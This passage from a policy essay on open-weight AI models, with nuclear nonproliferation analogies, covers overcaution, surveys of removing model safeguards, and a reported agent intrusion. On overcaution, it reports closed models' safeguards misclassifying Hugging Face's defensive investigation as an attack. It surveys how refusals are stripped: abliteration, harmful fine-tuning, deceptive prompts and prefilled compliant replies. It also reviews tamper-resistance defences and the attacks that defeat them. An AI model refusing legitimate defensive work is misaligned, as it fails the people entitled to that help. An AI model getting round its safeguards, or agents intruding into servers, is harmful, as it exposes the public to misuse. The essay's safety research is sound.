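A regulator could broaden the rule to cover any change to the weights that removes refusals. It would then apply to whoever makes the change, but most users never change the weights themselves. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* notes that an average person can simply download a non-refusing model. By Weidmann's figures, the broader rule would apply to one person for every 3,700 downloads.

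To reach the other users, a rule would have to cover copying and distribution, so the policies of websites such as Hugging Face matter. Public distribution is fairly visible at the moment, and researchers can count abliterated models largely because uploaders label them as such. If hosts began to remove them, uploaders would have a reason to drop the label or move elsewhere, and the counts would become less reliable. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep his tool available if platforms take down abliterated models.

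Some users would not need an altered model. In Anthropic's tests, a deceptive prompt got past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 in 64 percent of attempts, and another simple method did so in 92 percent. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had even weaker safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 did block some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did.

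The computing power to run the largest models is the one input that is still scarce. Editing GLM-5.3 takes little work, but Tom's Hardware notes that running the edited model at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Hadley reports that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and most people could not run a model of that size at home. They would have to use a service like Abliteration.ai, whose operator can see who is paying and can close an account. Hadley therefore wants companies that run altered models at scale to make proportionate checks on their customers. He also expects that someone could offer an altered model from a country with permissive laws, and smaller altered models already run on ordinary laptops without any operator.

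## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: releasing knowledge or adding it

Abliteration stops a model from refusing but teaches it nothing new. Fine-tuning to add capabilities, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists separately from undoing safety training, makes a model better at a dangerous task. If a released model already contains the dangerous knowledge, as spent fuel contains plutonium, an attacker only has to remove its refusals. But if the attacker has to add knowledge or skill first, the process may include a more expensive step that somebody could control.

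OpenAI tried both releasing knowledge its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b already had and adding more, before it published the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the altered model, whose weights they did not release, with models that people could already use.

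### How the test worked

The researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could afford a lot of extra training. This attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist material and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. Even $1 million is 5,000 times the $200 that Lermen's group budgeted for removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals. The seven-figure budget is hypothetical, and OpenAI did not publish the cost of its own experiment.

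OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To stop refusals, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

To add capability in biology, OpenAI trained the model to do specialist tasks while searching the web. It gave the model extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the area where early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the player has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text.

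The comparison models included three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from it with clever prompting. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

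Four of the biology tests have human scores to compare with. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper give these results:

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten, hands-on knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the measure | Between the two |
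| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

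### What stopping refusals achieved, and what training added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to stopping refusals and to web browsing. The effect of refusals is clearest in the written answers about biological threats, the only one of the four tests that the released model often refused. The released model scored about zero on that test, and the altered version beat the experts. The altered version could also search the web, so its score alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was in the weights. But the three Chinese models did about as well without web access once the researchers had used prompts to get round their refusals. Large models therefore probably learn much of what is needed for the test in pretraining.

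On the other three tests, refusals had hardly lowered the model's scores. Browsing and further training could still raise them, but the model remained worse than experts at finding laboratory errors, even after training specifically for that task.

Web browsing is not clearly a case of either releasing knowledge or adding it. A model that looks something up is using public information that a person could also find, though probably more slowly. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to browse before its release, so an attacker would get some of the benefit just by connecting it to a search tool. The researchers then improved its browsing further.

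The causes are easier to separate in the cybersecurity results. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing barely mattered, since the trained model did not try it in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 percent. The remaining cause, the extra training, had a very small effect. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was still 3 points below o3's. No model could complete an attack unaided in any of the five simulated computer networks.

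The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking. The researchers tried other ways to improve it, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many tries, but one who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

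So even OpenAI, using its own training software, added little to gpt-oss through specialised training, perhaps partly because it had already trained the model heavily before release. A model whose developer had trained it less might gain more.

The study is also better evidence about adding skill than about adding knowledge. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it knows, while pretraining on new text gives it new facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. They did not try more pretraining, for example on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, though it might have achieved more. Their training sets were small and their tools fairly basic, so a real worst case could be somewhat worse than the one they measured.

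### METR's review

OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding its own releases safe, so outside checks are important. It asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. In earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on every biology test except ProtocolQA, which was one of four. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on that test, as did any argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model, then added training tasks that resembled it. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which measures a similar ability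 using material that is not online. o3 scored below the experts on that test too, which somewhat strengthens the case that it was below High.

METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's response to one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

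Only about one in five experts with a PhD scored above 63 percent on the multiple-choice test, but every model in the comparison did. No model scored above 80 percent, the result of taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI could truthfully report that gpt-oss had beaten most experts or that it had not beaten their combined answers, depending on which baseline it chose. If OpenAI published its choice before testing, outsiders could check that it had not picked the baseline to suit the result.

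OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, probably because it considers the request for criteria only partly met. One of the urgent proposals that OpenAI declined was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap.

OpenAI wanted METR's review to include only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI approve METR's account of the review before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

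METR notes that the review did not cover one scenario. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publish the new weights. An attacker could download them and would only have to remove any remaining refusals. A dangerous model seems more likely to come about this way than through an attacker spending a million dollars on training, because the start-up has a legitimate reason to pay for the training.

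### The safety gap

The gpt-oss study covers one model in depth. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares ten models of different sizes to measure how much refusals limit their dangerous capability. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying accuracy by compliance. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is how much this product rises when somebody removes the safeguards.

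The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, answered 85 percent of the biology questions correctly. It complied with 3 percent of the dangerous biology requests as released, and with 80 percent after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. That gives:

- Before removal: 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03
- After removal: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- Safety gap: 0.68 − 0.03 = 0.65

The same calculation for the other models, using the published biology figures, gives this table:

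| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67%, 67% | 75%, 79% | 0.03 |
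| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75%, 75% | 43%, 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81%, 82% | 20%, 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 0.60 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. As with Llama 2-Chat, the fine-tuning released knowledge the models already had.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This is true overall, but the gap narrows slightly between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight Llama models, because the larger one already answered 18 percent of dangerous requests as released. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it answered most of the requests before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning damaged it. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model has little relevant knowledge or that its safeguards were weak from the start. The figure after the safeguards are removed is a better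 guide to risk, and for the Llama models it rises steadily with size, from 0.33 to 0.68.

Fine-tuning also does less unintended damage to larger models. The share of harmless trivia questions answered well fell from 80 to 58 percent for the 1-billion-weight Llama model, but only from 97 to 92 percent for the 405-billion-weight model. Abliteration barely changed the quality of these answers at any size where the researchers could apply it.

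These products are rough estimates. The multiple-choice questions are mostly harmless ones on related subjects, because publishing dangerous questions with their correct answers would itself be dangerous. If models do worse on the dangerous questions, the method overestimates the risk. Random guessing also scores about 25 percent on questions with four options, which makes the weakest models look more capable than they are.

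Still, the method shows why testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. As released, the largest and smallest Llama models score 0.03 and 0.01, so they look almost equally safe. With the safeguards removed, the largest scores about twice as high as the smallest. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models this way, so OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was unusually thorough by comparison.

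### Does a release matter if similar models already exist?

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from models and sources already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. If OpenAI had withheld its model, an attacker could have downloaded one of the others and gotten nearly as much help.

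The comparison was slightly uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for the worst case but did not do the same to rival models. This unevenness probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it supports OpenAI's conclusion.

Withholding models also has disadvantages. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and act if their capabilities grew.

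In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack.

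Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single release, but it works badly for a series of them. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, which reduced gpt-oss's marginal risk even though the model itself hadn't changed. Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, the next developer could use it as a baseline too.

Suppose that ten developers in succession each release a model 3 points better than the best one available. A difference that small is within the noise on some of these tests, so each developer could honestly report a negligible marginal risk. The best available model would nevertheless end up 30 points better than when they started. And nobody can take any of those points back, since release is permanent, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

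Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large jump. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute limit such as OpenAI's High level would solve the problem in principle, because it doesn't change when other developers release new models. But METR's complaint applies here too, because if OpenAI doesn't say where the limit is, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has moved.

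A Canadian diplomat used the same reasoning in 1960 to explain why Canada had stayed in the Indian reactor project despite its weak controls. He may well have been right about India, but a supplier that reasons this way can justify almost any sale if a competitor could supply the goods or the customer could make them. This is partly why supplier states agreed on common rules after 1974.

### Stronger open-weight models in 2026

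Open-weight models have improved considerably since the gpt-oss study. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, removed the safeguards from several of them and found the work "pretty trivial and low-cost". Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that these models were quite comparable in capability to the leading ones. She also says that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. RAND's tests don't establish how much a model helps with the later steps.

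GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on those tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government institutes, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than any previous open-weight model but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so nobody had to remove them. The results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, notes that the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched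 off, so the comparison measures their capabilities rather than what the public can get from them.

Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a network (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model could do that without help. The two simulations differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but the improvement in about a year looks much larger than anything OpenAI achieved by training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles. Moonshot has since released the weights. An attacker who wanted a better hacking model in August 2025 would probably have done better to wait for Kimi K3 than to spend a million dollars on fine-tuning.

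### Is adding capability a narrower step?

Capability-adding fine-tuning does need scarcer inputs than safeguard removal:

| | Safeguard removal | Capability-adding fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 10 to 100 harmful examples, or no training at all for abliteration | Specialist tasks and a reliable way to grade them |
| Skill | Little, with free automated tools | Expertise in reinforcement learning and in the dangerous field |
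| Computing | From under $5 to about $200 | Seven figures in dollars, on OpenAI's assumption |
| Effect on gpt-oss | Refusals fell to nearly zero | Modest gains in biology and no clear gain in hacking |

Specialist material and skill may be more of an obstacle to adding knowledge than money is. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology training sets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Someone who already has that expertise needs the model's help less, so the people with the most to gain from an improved model are the least able to make one. Removing a model's refusals doesn't require such material or skill.

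A company that rents out chips can also notice a seven-figure computing job more easily than an hour on one chip. It could refuse the job if it knew what the customer was training. But many honest customers run jobs this large, and the company can't tell from the amount of computing what a model is being trained on.

A ban on adding capabilities would block more legitimate work than a ban on removing safeguards. Pharmaceutical companies have good reasons to train models in biology, as security firms do to train them to find software flaws. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* calls this freedom to expand a model's capabilities one of the most useful properties of open models. The same training can unintentionally produce a dangerous skill. But a rule against improving models at biology would fall almost entirely on honest researchers, and a rule that depended on the trainer's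 purpose would lead to the kind of dispute that Canada and India had over a "peaceful" nuclear explosion.

Attackers can also do without capability-adding fine-tuning fairly easily. Stopping refusals and adding a search tool gave gpt-oss most of its gains in biology, and an attacker who waits can download a stronger general model. Capability-adding fine-tuning is therefore closer to a narrow step in the inputs it needs, but not in its uses or in the alternatives to it. It also stays scarce only until one well-funded group publishes the trained weights, because everyone else can then download them.

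## Filtered training data and tamper-resistant models

Before supplier states tried to control reprocessing, American officials hoped to change nuclear material so that it could be used in a reactor but not in a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, a State Department plan for international control of atomic energy, called this "denaturing". A supplier would mix the explosive form of uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two forms, so a recipient who wanted a bomb would first have to build a complicated separation plant. A few weeks after the report, a group of government scientists cautioned that in some cases denaturing would make a weapon less effective but not prevent one.

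Denaturing works well for uranium. Nobody can make a practical bomb from reactor fuel with 5 percent uranium 235, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. But starting with this fuel instead of natural uranium saves most of the work of enrichment, which comes in the early stages.

Plutonium is harder to denature. Some of the plutonium 239 in a reactor absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium 240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and give off neutrons. In a bomb, those neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and blow the device apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7 percent plutonium 240. Removing fuel early keeps that share low, which is why Canadian inspectors were unsettled in 1968 to find India doing it. Fuel normally stays in power reactors much longer, and its "reactor-grade" plutonium usually contains more than 18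 percent plutonium 240.

Reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, although some supporters of civil reprocessing argued that it was useless for them. In 1977 the American government disclosed that it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in 1962 the term covered any plutonium with more than 7 percent plutonium-240, and the government has not published the exact figure for the plutonium it tested. But in 1997 the US Department of Energy concluded that even a group using first-generation designs could build a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium with an assured yield of one or a few kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. An advanced nuclear state could build a much better one.

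Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment in an enrichment plant before anyone can use it in a bomb. Reactor-grade plutonium is already usable, and a skilled designer can work around its drawbacks. AI developers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is like supplying low-enriched uranium, and making the knowledge awkward to recover, which is like relying on the drawbacks of reactor-grade plutonium.

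### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer rehearses attacks on a finished model before releasing it. The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge by training the model until its internal activity on hazardous texts looks random. An attacker could easily undo this step on its own. So the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 updates, measures how much of the knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Tamirisa's group repeated this 750 times with varied attacks. Each adjustment tries to reduce a weighted sum, in which *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims:

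- Total = *a* × (success of the simulated attack) + *b* × (damage to ordinary abilities)

Without the second term, the developer could defeat every attack by filling the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

The way the developer scores the simulated attack also matters. The researchers first tried to maximize the attacked model's prediction errors. The errors rose sharply for the first few updates and then fell back, so the attacker only had to keep training. Pushing the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty, with its predictions spread evenly over the possible next words, worked better. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in the 64 updates.

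The researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and attacked the result in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 updates. They measured its knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, where random guessing scores 25 percent:

| Subject | Ordinary model | TAR model before attack | TAR model after attack | Accuracy in other subjects, ordinary and TAR |
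|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Four other methods of suppressing knowledge left biosecurity scores of 61 to 66 percent after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. But it also lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals had barely reduced its general ability, so adding this defence would weaken a model for honest users far more than removing an ordinary one weakens it for attackers.

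TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the version meant to keep refusing gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR protected less consistently against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which Lermen's group had used on Llama 2-Chat.

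### Tests by other researchers

Xiangyu Qi, whose group had weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals with ten examples, later tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, using the models that the defences' developers had released (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). By then TAR's developers were claiming resistance to as many as 5,000 updates. Qi's group kept closely to the original tests, but both defences could fail when the researchers simply repeated the attacks with a different random seed.

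In the original RepNoise test, the attacker always used the training examples in the same order. When Qi's group shuffled them and ran each attack five times, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama 2-Chat in two attack configurations. Small changes to the training software or the wording around the test questions could also change the result. A defence that works on average may still offer little protection, because an attacker needs only one success and can repeat a cheap attack many times.

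Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, like those for safes certified to resist common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such claims would be more honest, but a 15-minute rating is useful mainly because burglars fear interruption, and someone who has downloaded a model can work on it undisturbed for months.

Many defences fail when fine-tuning continues for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, not including TAR, on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three intensities and measured its harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 as training continued. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. Under the most intense attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

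One defence, VAA, did protect one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr started with a general ability score of only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so small differences between defences mean little, though 72 increases out of 72 are unlikely to be due to chance. They note that the developer has to finalise the defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

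An attacker may not need to train at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, built two defences into Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. One was TAR and the other was SEAM, which is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. They then used abliteration, which edits out refusals without training. The 8-billion-weight models gave harmful answers to these shares of one set of test requests:

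| Defence | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

TAR held up best, but it isn't clear how well. On a second set of requests, the paper gives TAR's harmful share after abliteration as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another. The researchers also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the edit worked, which makes the attack look more effective. But ten variations chosen in advance using other requests still had, on average, 85 percent of the success rate of all 96. Starting the model's reply with a few compliant words, another method that needs no training, added much less on models of this size.

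Other researchers found the same weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three models with 1 to 9 billion weights, again without any training. One had a self-destructive defence, and the developers of another had built safety into its pretraining.

Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks that a developer rehearses, which reduced the success of attacks that involve no training by 10 to 20 percent. They attribute the remaining weakness to harmful knowledge from pretraining that the defences leave in the model. The defended models are similar to reactor-grade plutonium, which is harder to use in a weapon than weapons-grade plutonium but still contains the fissile isotopes.

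### Making harmful tasks harder to fine-tune

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model have ordinary reasons, so an ideal defence would block only harmful fine-tuning. SEAM attempts this by training the model so that weight changes that improve harmful answers also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker could still get the model to comply with harmful requests, but it should then be too damaged to be useful.

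CTRAP, another self-destructive defence, was among the six that Zloczower's group tested. On the Zephyr model, the most intense attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered general ability only from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker would probably accept. The tests used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, looked instead at the order in which models learn tasks. Their models learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, working out from examples which one to copy. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with nine examples of one task for every one of the other and moved gradually to an even mix. The researchers then trained each model to refuse one of the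 two tasks.

The models that had started with an even mix also gave refusals on the task they were supposed to keep doing. This happened much less in the models that had started with mostly one task, because they had learned the tasks in more separate parts of the network. Disabling one part of these models cut accuracy on one task to about 2 percent but left it at 99 percent on the other. In the evenly trained models, the same change cut accuracy on both tasks to around half or less.

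The main models had two layers containing roughly 400,000 weights, estimated from their published dimensions, or about 1/17,000 as many as a 7-billion-weight model. Bruijns and colleagues also tried four layers and an artificial language with its own rules. Their work concerns how precisely a developer can suppress a task, not how to stop an attacker from restoring it. If large models can also keep tasks separate, a developer could suppress dangerous abilities with less harm to useful ones, but the separation might also make it easier for an attacker to restore the dangerous ones.

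### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals can't release knowledge the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could help with weapons.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing power, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program searched each document for technical terms from a list and approved those with fewer than two, about 92 percent of the pretraining documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest by their meaning. The two stages together used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers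 skipped the second stage and discarded every document the program had not approved, about 8 percent of the pretraining text, because they preferred losing harmless documents to letting dangerous ones through.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated ones. They measured the targeted knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that presented each answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

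The filtered models were still resisting after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas existing defences had usually failed within a few hundred updates. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers apply after pretraining. The amount of text in the attack is also large relative to what the model had read:

- Text in the attack ÷ text in training = 300 million ÷ 550 billion = about 1 part in 1,800

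The comparable share for removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals was about 1 part in 2 million, assuming a million tokens of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the missing knowledge either. It did quickly undo circuit breaking, an alternative defence that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to a longer attack to be finding enough good text on the missing subject, rather than computing power. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per GPU, and they concede that anyone who can run a short attack can afford a few thousand more updates. The team that made the public test and its accompanying documents, which cover three fields, reported spending more than $200,000. Genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker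 would need.

An attacker therefore has to fine-tune a filtered model to add the missing capability, which takes scarcer inputs than removing safeguards. A filtered model resembles low-enriched uranium in that the recipient has to do substantial further work to make it dangerous. The comparison overstates the protection from filtering in one way, because further enrichment requires an industrial plant, whereas the scientific papers an attacker would train the model on are easy to copy.

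These results come from small, fairly weak models. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version got half of the public test right, and didn't give them the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text that the filter let through. They also note that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

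### How the missing knowledge can come back

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. Web browsing contributed to the gains in biology when OpenAI altered gpt-oss.

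The researchers argue that search adds only limited danger, because a person could do the same search without a model. This is fair for a single fact in an easily found document, but less convincing when the hard part is finding and combining information from many papers.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from using the supplied passages. But when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages, every combination of defences failed. The researchers also tried training models on false information about the dangerous subjects. This did not reliably help and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology gave them more exposure to the subject.

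Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It suits specialised biology, which depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request, and filters aimed at such behaviour have not made models reliably harder to corrupt. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for some narrower topics. Hacking is especially hard to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

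Honest users may also put the missing material back. The biology start-up in METR's example might do this if it retrained a filtered model and published the new weights. The removed documents are a ready-made training set for this, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome enough. On current evidence, filtering the training data adds more to that burden than defences applied afterwards, and it reduces general ability less than TAR does. But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot fix the capable unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. If a filter missed something, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

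A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents is more useful when the developer runs the model on its own machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. A vaccine researcher could then get help from the model without anyone putting the dangerous knowledge back into its weights.

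## Keeping the weights with the supplier or a licensed holder

Under Russia's arrangement for the Bushehr power station, Iran would get the electricity and Russia would take back the spent fuel. An AI developer can do something similar by keeping a model's weights and selling only access to the model, including hosted fine-tuning for customers who want to adapt it. Because the weights never leave the developer, this avoids one weakness of fuel return, which leaves spent fuel in the customer's country until it is shipped.

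But hosted fine-tuning has a weakness that fuel return doesn't. If a customer sends in harmful training examples and the developer doesn't notice, the developer removes the safeguards from its own model and then lets the customer query it.

### Attacks on hosted models

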